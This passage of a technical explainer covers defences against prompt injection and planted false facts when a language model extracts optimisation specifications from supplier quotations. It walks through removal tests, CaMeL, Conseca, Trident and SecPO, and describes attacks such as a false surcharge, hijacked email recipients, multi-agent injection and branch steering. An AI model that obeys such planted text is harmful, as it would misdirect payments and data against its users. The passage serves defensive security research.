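| Limit per supplier | 600 | 600 | 600 | Missing |

When B's quotation is removed, A's price falls from 53 to 50, so the quotation had raised it. B is allowed to set only its own price and capacity, so the program reports the change. Back-translating the same specification and comparing the result with all the documents would not have flagged it.

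The program has to compare specifications rather than the solver's plans, because removing any document changes the plan and so makes that document look decisive. Without B's quotation, A is the only supplier left, and the 60% rule limits it to 600 tonnes, so no plan exists. Removing A's quotation has the same effect, and removing the policy changes the order to 200 tonnes from A and 800 from B.

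The procedure could also find a missing constraint. If B's quotation falsely stated that the 60% rule did not apply to this order, the full specification would omit the limit per supplier, but the run without B's quotation would include it. That run would serve as the reference formulation that Li and Hai's tests needed to find missing constraints.

### Influence is normal in extraction

For a tool call, strong influence from an outside document is often suspicious, since the user normally decides whether to send an email or move money. In extraction, the documents are supposed to influence the extracted values. In the table above, removing a document changed a field in six cases, and five of them are legitimate. For example, A's quotation has to set A's price, and the policy has to set the limit. In the sixth case, B's quotation changed A's price. The size of the influence would not help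 to identify this case, because B's quotation moved A's price by only $3 but completely determined B's own price.

Whether a change is acceptable depends on whether the source was entitled to set the field, which a removal test can't determine. The firm has to define this in its list of which sources may set which fields, and that list is hard to get right. For example, a carrier might truthfully announce a $3 fuel charge on deliveries from A. A list that lets only A's quotation set A's cost would cause a false alarm, but one that lets any carrier change it would give an attacker another way to do so.

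A source can also lie about a field it is entitled to set. If B overstated its own capacity, the test would show only that B's quotation set B's capacity, which is allowed, and would not reveal the lie. Influence on the objective is easier to judge, because a purchasing firm could reasonably forbid all outside documents from changing what the solver minimises. Any influence they had on the objective would then be a violation.

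### Separating an effect from noise

Language models don't always give the same answer to the same input. He and colleagues set the models' randomness to zero and fixed the random seeds where they could, and still saw occasional differences between runs. When AttriGuard required exact agreement between the two runs instead of using a judge, GPT-4.1-mini completed 64.7% of harmless tasks, down from 70.6%.

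Suppose the model accidentally leaves out the 60% rule in 5% of extractions. With ten documents there are 11 runs, one with everything and ten with a document missing. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one run omits the rule is

1 − 0.95¹¹ = 43%.

The program would then attribute the error to whichever document was missing from that run, or to every document if the error was in the full run. Running each version five times and taking the majority value for each field would make such errors much less likely. The chance that at least three of five runs omit the rule is about 0.12% for a single version and about 1.3% for at least one of the 11 versions.

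The program should also send the majority value to the solver, because a specification from a separate run might contain an error that the others did not. Voting makes an attack less likely to succeed if it works in a minority of runs, but more likely if it works in most of them. If the model accepted B's false surcharge in 30% of runs, the surcharge would win a vote of five only 16% of the time. If the model accepted it in 70% of runs, it would win 84% of the time. But an attack that works so often also shows up clearly when the program compares the full version with the one that lacks B's quotation.

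### When two documents contain the same false statement

Suppose a trade newsletter among the documents repeats the false surcharge in B's quotation. If either document is removed, the model still reads about the surcharge in the other and writes 53, so the program finds that neither document changed A's price. An attacker who can place text in two documents could exploit this.

Experiments on other uses of the method show the same weakness. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested how well removing passages reveals where a model's claims came from. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, leave-one-out runs scored between 0.541 and 0.667 on six models. When the evidence was redundant, a model could produce the same value from the remaining sources or from its own memory. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found the same problem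 with teams of agents. Removing one agent appeared to make no difference if an identical copy could do the same work.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, accounts for duplicates by averaging each source's contribution over every order in which the sources could be added. When B's quotation is added before the newsletter, the quotation raises A's price by $3 and the newsletter adds nothing. In the opposite order, the newsletter raises the price by $3 and the quotation adds nothing. Each therefore has a Shapley value of $1.50, while leave-one-out gives each zero.

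Computing exact Shapley values normally requires evaluating every combination of sources, so many methods evaluate only a sample. *MaxShapley* (2025), which aims to credit the sources behind AI search results, does not need sampling. It scores each source once on how well it supports each point in an answer, then uses arithmetic to turn those scores into each source's share of the credit.

A similar shortcut for specifications would be to extract one from each document alone. B's quotation and the newsletter would each produce a surcharge for A, so the program could report both. These runs would miss a false statement split between two documents, such as a fee code in one and its meaning in the other. Leave-one-out runs would catch that attack, because removing either document would break it. Each test can therefore catch some attacks that the other misses.

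### How many runs it takes

*AttriBoT* (2024) gives the basic count for leave-one-out: one run with everything, plus one for each source. These are the totals for ten documents, counting each separate extraction as one run:

| Test | One run per version | Five runs per version |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out each document | 11 | 55 |
| Also extract from each document alone | 21 | 105 |
| Leave out each document and each pair | 56 | 280 |
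| Every combination of documents | 1,024 | 5,120 |

Fifty-five extractions might be acceptable for a large monthly order but not for a chatbot that has to answer in seconds. The runs are independent, so a firm could do them at the same time. CausalArmor processes all its versions in a single batch on its small model. Using a small model may be riskier for extraction, since it might accept different false statements than the main model does.

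A firm can also reduce the number of runs by removing only documents that an outsider could have written. In the purchasing example, these are the two quotations, so there are three versions and 15 runs. If the program flags B's quotation and that quotation has 40 sentences, repeatedly removing half of the suspect text would isolate a single false sentence in about six steps, or 30 more runs. If B had stated the surcharge in two places, this search could fail for the same reason as with two documents.

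## Keeping untrusted text out of the part that sets the objective

A removal test finds a document's influence only after the model has written the specification. A firm that knows who may set each field can act earlier by never showing suppliers' text to the model that writes the objective. RoboGuard's shielded model and AuthGuard-R's signed missions apply the same idea to robots, but researchers have developed it furthest for software agents.

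### From two models to CaMeL

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing an assistant between two language models. The privileged model reads the user's request and can use tools. The quarantined model reads emails and web pages but has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, stores the quarantined model's output under labels such as VAR1, and the privileged model handles only the labels. To summarise an email, the privileged model directs the controller to fetch it, have the quarantined model summarise it and display the result. Willison allowed the controller to pass the quarantined model's answer to the privileged model only if the answer is a choice from a fixed set of categories, which the controller can check.

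The proposal had a gap. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, so text planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model's plan stays the same, but the document goes to the attacker.

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind closed this gap in 2025 with a system called CaMeL. Willison (2025) explains it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, using the example of a request to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder.

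1. The privileged model reads only the request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the email, asks the quarantined model for an address and sends the reminder there.
2. A special interpreter runs the program. When the quarantined model returns an address, the interpreter records that it came from the email.
3. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the values and their provenance against a security policy. In this case it sends the message only if the recipient is trusted, and otherwise it can ask the user.

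*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) formalizes such systems. With two models, an injection can corrupt only an answer that the plan uses. An attacker could therefore still edit a solver's data but could not rewrite its objective or constraints.

### What the separation costs

Dongol also notes that a system that refuses every action is trivially secure, so researchers have to measure completed tasks as well. *Trident* (2026), which presents a successor to CaMeL, reports these figures for CaMeL itself:

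| Benchmark and model | Attack success, without and with CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 34.1%, 0% | 82.5%, 42.3% |
| AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0%, 0% | 86.6%, 46.4% |
| ReplanInject, GPT-4.1 | 68.1%, 0% | about 86%, 7.4% |

In ReplanInject, a benchmark introduced in the same paper, the right actions nearly always depend on what the agent reads.

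*SecureClaw* (2026) found the same pattern in an adapted version of CaMeL, which stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. CaMeL also uses more computation than an undefended agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens on the median task.

The policies cause much of this loss. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halves the number of banking tasks it completes. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL without policies on a benchmark for teams of agents. Task success fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The loss in task success from planning in advance may therefore continue to shrink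 as models improve.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks CaMeL's program against rules in temporal logic before it runs. If the program breaks a rule, the privileged model receives an example of the violation and tries again. This repair loop is safer than the ones in optimisation tools because it runs before any tool has returned untrusted text. The check also catches faults that CaMeL's policies can't express, such as a plan that opens an incident ticket and never resolves it. However, CaMeL and the extended system blocked the same 17 of 97 ordinary tasks, so the check doesn't remove the loss of usefulness.

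### Gaps between the two sides

The separation can fail when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of agents, each running CaMeL, in which a coordinator asked one agent for data on job applicants, then told a second agent to send a summary to a colleague. An attacker's text in the database became part of the summary, which the coordinator included in its instruction to the second agent. The second agent treated the whole instruction as trusted, so it also emailed the data to an outsider.

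One remedy gives each agent separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter keeps tool output out of the instruction channel. On a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the two channels. Optimisation tools that pass text from one language model to the next, such as ORPilot, might need the same precaution.

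The provenance records can also have gaps. Garby and colleagues show that CaMeL updates a variable's record only on the branch of an if-statement that the program takes. In their example, a skipped assignment reveals a secret, but the records don't show it. A program that added the 60% rule unless a document granted an exemption might have a similar fault, because no record would link the rule's absence to the document. Garby and colleagues built an alternative with machine-checked proofs about how information flows, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

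An attacker can also exploit choices that the plan already contains. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The privileged model must plan for every screen it expects, so plans average about 40 branches, compared with about four in AgentDojo. This design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. But an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could send the agent down the branch for closing such notices, and the agent's click would then open the attacker's website. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering.

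### Security policies written from trusted text

Another design lets the planning model read everything but isolates the model that writes the rules from untrusted text. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes one such system, called Conseca. For each task, a language model reads the user's request and other trusted information, such as the user's list of email addresses. It then writes a policy that states which tool calls the task may use, limits their arguments, and gives a reason for each rule. Ordinary code checks every action against the policy.

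In one test, an email asked the agent to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities. The unrestricted agent did so even when its user had only asked it to sort emails into categories. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. The agent completed an average of 12.0 of 20 tasks with Conseca, compared with 14.0 without restrictions. The test used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now an old model.

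Conseca's planner still reads the attacker's text, so it can propose a series of actions that are each permitted but harmful together, as *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out. For instance, several payments could each be below a limit while their total is far above it.

*Trident* combines the two approaches. One model plans, a second reads untrusted text and a third writes the policy from trusted text. The policy can limit the number and order of actions, which addresses repeated payments. It can also include templates with blanks. In the paper's example, a manager forwards a caterer's email to the user, who asks the agent to deal with it. Before any model reads the email, the policy allows one payment of up to $5,000 to an account in the firm's own vendor records. The email can determine which of three listed vendors the agent pays,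 but a new account number in it has no effect.

The planner can learn only limited facts from untrusted text, which the system measures in bits. A yes-or-no answer uses one bit, and a choice among three vendors uses log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If an administrator allows *n* bits in total, including signals such as a failed action, the paper proves that an attacker can produce at most 2ⁿ different courses of action. In the tests, the median run on ReplanInject used at least 19 bits for the answers alone. That allows over 500,000 courses of action, so the limit is too loose to explain the results. The paper attributes them to keeping the text hidden from the planner, the policies and the user's review.

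The system completed between 54% and 74% of ReplanInject tasks under attack, depending on the model. No attack succeeded if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action. If the user approved every request, up to 4.8% of attacks succeeded.

### A design sketch for optimisation

The same separation could protect a specification. The sketch below applies it to the fictional purchasing example. Nobody seems to have built or tested this design.

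1. A model on the trusted side reads the employee's request and the firm's purchasing policy, but no quotations. It writes the objective and the constraints, leaving a blank wherever a number must come from a supplier.
2. For each blank, the trusted side states the type of value, the permitted range and the only document that may fill it. An employee can approve the result before anyone opens a quotation.
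3. A second model, with no tools or memory of earlier calls, reads one quotation at a time and returns a number for each of that document's blanks.
4. Ordinary code rejects anything that is not a number within its range, then puts the accepted numbers into the blanks.
5. The solver runs only this combined specification.

With square brackets marking the blanks, the template is:

- minimise [A's price] × a + [B's price] × b
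- subject to a + b = 1,000
- a ≤ [A's capacity] and b ≤ [B's capacity]
- a ≤ 600 and b ≤ 600
- a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0

| Blank | Type of value | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's price | Dollars per tonne | 45 to 55 | A's quotation |
| B's price | Dollars per tonne | 45 to 55 | B's quotation |
| A's capacity | Tonnes | 0 to 2,000 | A's quotation |
| B's capacity | Tonnes | 0 to 2,000 | B's quotation |

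A sentence in B's quotation can't give the solver a new goal or remove the 60% rule, because there is no blank for either. B's false claim of a $3 surcharge can't change A's price either, because the model that fills in that price is not given B's quotation. If the model were given both quotations together, it might return 53 as A's price, which is within the allowed range.

If the solver finds no plan, the system should tell a person rather than have the trusted model repair the template, since an automatic repair could drop the 60% rule. The design also depends on the employee not pasting a supplier's text into the request, a weakness Willison pointed out in the original proposal.

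### False numbers within the range

A supplier can still lie in the blanks it fills in. If B quotes $49 instead of $52, the solver buys 600 tonnes from B. The firm benefits if the contract holds B to that price, but loses $400 if B can later charge $52. Overstated capacity is harder to fix with a contract, because a contract can't make a supplier deliver 400 tonnes if it isn't able to.

Ranges stop absurd values but can still allow false values that change the plan. Suppose B alters A's quotation so that A's price reads $53. The plan changes at $52, so a range of $45 to $55 would let the false price change it. A range ending at $52 would prevent this but would also reject a genuine price of $53.

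The size of the price error limits the damage. Adding a false $3 per tonne to A's price raises the apparent cost of the correct plan, which buys 600 tonnes from A, by $1,800. It raises the apparent cost of the corrupted plan, which buys 400 tonnes from A, by $1,200. The error therefore shifts the comparison by $600, so the solver chooses the corrupted plan only if its true cost is at most $600 higher. Here it is $400 higher. In general, the extra cost of one false price is at most the size of the error times the number of tonnes it moves. The 60% rule also limits the damage because it stops any price from moving more than 200 tonnes.

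The firm can avoid using the quotation for the most important numbers. It could take A's price from a signed contract or its own records, just as *Trident* takes account numbers from vendor records. The sensitivity analysis described earlier shows which numbers matter most, and here they include A's price but not its capacity.

### Plans that hold up across a range

Robust optimisation looks for a plan that works for every value in a range, without assuming that any value is more likely than another. This suits a problem with an attacker, who may choose the worst value.

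Suppose A states a capacity of 800 tonnes, but the firm's records suggest that A might deliver as little as 500. Under a robust plan, the firm buys no more than 500 tonnes from A, so it buys 500 from each supplier for $51,000. This costs $200 more than the original plan, but the firm still gets all its material if A can deliver only 500 tonnes.

Prices need more care because the standard method minimises the highest possible cost. If the firm believes that A's price is between $50 and $53 and that B's is exactly $52, the highest cost occurs when A charges $53, so the solver buys 600 tonnes from B, as B wanted.

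A better choice here is to minimise the largest regret, meaning the extra cost compared with the best plan for the price that turns out to be true:

| Tonnes from A | Regret if A charges $50 | Regret if A charges $53 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | $0 | $200 | $200 |
| 533⅓ | $133 | $133 | $133 |
| 400 | $400 | $0 | $400 |

The middle plan gives B only 67 more tonnes than the correct plan, instead of 200, and costs the firm $133 if the surcharge is false. This works only if the range comes from the firm's own knowledge, because an attacker can set the range if the firm widens it whenever a document makes a claim.

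### When the constraints are in the documents

The main objection to all these designs is that real documents often contain constraints as well as numbers. A supplier's quotation may specify a minimum order, a discount for large quantities or a month without deliveries. A model that has never read the quotation has no basis for including these terms in the template, so the solver may produce a plan that nobody can carry out.

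CaMeL's poor results on ReplanInject support the objection. In 574 of 1,215 runs with GPT-4.1, a policy blocked an action because it depended on untrusted data, even though the action contained nothing from the attacker. Tsai and Bagdasarian report the same limitation in Conseca, which can't predict what a task will need if the details are in someone else's email. Benchmarks can hide the problem. Only 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks depend on data in this way, and Wang and colleagues found that many defences look effective because they suppress the surrounding text that real tasks need.

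One option is for the trusted side to write standard forms for optional constraints, such as minimum orders, discounts and closed months. A document can then determine which forms apply and what values fill their blanks. Nikolaou and colleagues use a similar method to turn a user's request into temporal logic. Their language model can only choose from ten types of requirement, such as "B only after A", and trusted code writes the formula.

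The trusted side can also ensure that outside documents only add constraints and never relax the firm's own. That protects the 60% rule, but an added constraint can still steer the plan. Suppose B's quotation sets a minimum order of 600 tonnes. A may supply only 600 of the 1,000 tonnes, so the firm needs B and has to buy 600 tonnes from it. The false surcharge produced the same plan, but a minimum order is a legitimate term for B to set. If that blank had a limit of 400 tonnes, the term would go to a buyer, who could negotiate.

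A short menu also makes testing easier. If a document can only switch ten constraints on or off, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible specifications. For a small problem, the firm could solve them all in advance and see which constraints favour which supplier.

The system can also ask a person whenever a document contains a term that the menu doesn't cover. In *Trident*, the system asked for approval about once per ReplanInject run, and most requests concerned the user's own task. That frequency may be reasonable for a monthly order, but people who approve many requests tend to stop reading them.

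These replies work less well as the user leaves more to the document. In the 18 ReplanInject tasks where the text determines which actions to take, the system completed only 22% to 41% of runs under attack. In three other tasks, the user said only where to look, as in "do what this email says". If the user approved every request, 14% to 28% of attacks on those three tasks succeeded. The paper concludes that no policy can always separate the user's wishes from the attacker's in such a task. An employee who asks for "whatever plan the supplier recommends" likewise lets the supplier set the objective.

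### Training models to ignore injected instructions

Training avoids this objection because it doesn't restrict what the model reads. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) starts with ordinary tasks that consist of an instruction and some data, inserts a second instruction into the data, and trains the model to prefer answers that follow the user's instruction over answers that follow the inserted one.

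An earlier method, Meta-SecAlign, did this too, but to keep the model useful it also kept it close to its original behaviour, which was insecure on inputs with an injection. Chen and colleagues instead imagine an ideal model that answers an input with an injection as the original model would answer the same input without it, and answers clean inputs as the original model does. The trainers have both versions of every input, so they can use the original model's answer to the clean version as the standard. They also train on stronger attacks, making up to 240 attempts to find an effective injection for each example.

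They then attacked a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with three automated methods that adapt to the defence. The most successful method worked 13.3% of the time, compared with 94.0% for the same model trained with Meta-SecAlign. On AgentDojo, an attacker with 800 attempts per task succeeded in 8.8% of cases instead of 78.8%. The model completed 90.7% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, about the same as before training.

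Training therefore reduces usefulness much less than CaMeL does, but it gives no guarantee, and a persistent attacker still sometimes succeeds. The two can also be combined. In the design sketch, this training would make the model that reads B's quotation less likely to obey a hidden instruction to return a lower price.

The training doesn't cover false facts that give no instruction. Chen and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model carries out the injected instruction. A model that reads about B's false surcharge and writes 53 has followed no instruction, so this would not count as a successful attack. The training also relies on labels that separate the user's instructions from untrusted data. Both quotations have the same label, and the model is supposed to take prices from them. The label doesn't show that only A may announce a surcharge on A's deliveries.

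Chen and colleagues name misleading information as a problem for future research. Their example is a false bug report that could lead a coding agent to download the attacker's software without being told to. They note that it is hard to specify what a model should do in such cases, because the report could also deceive a person.
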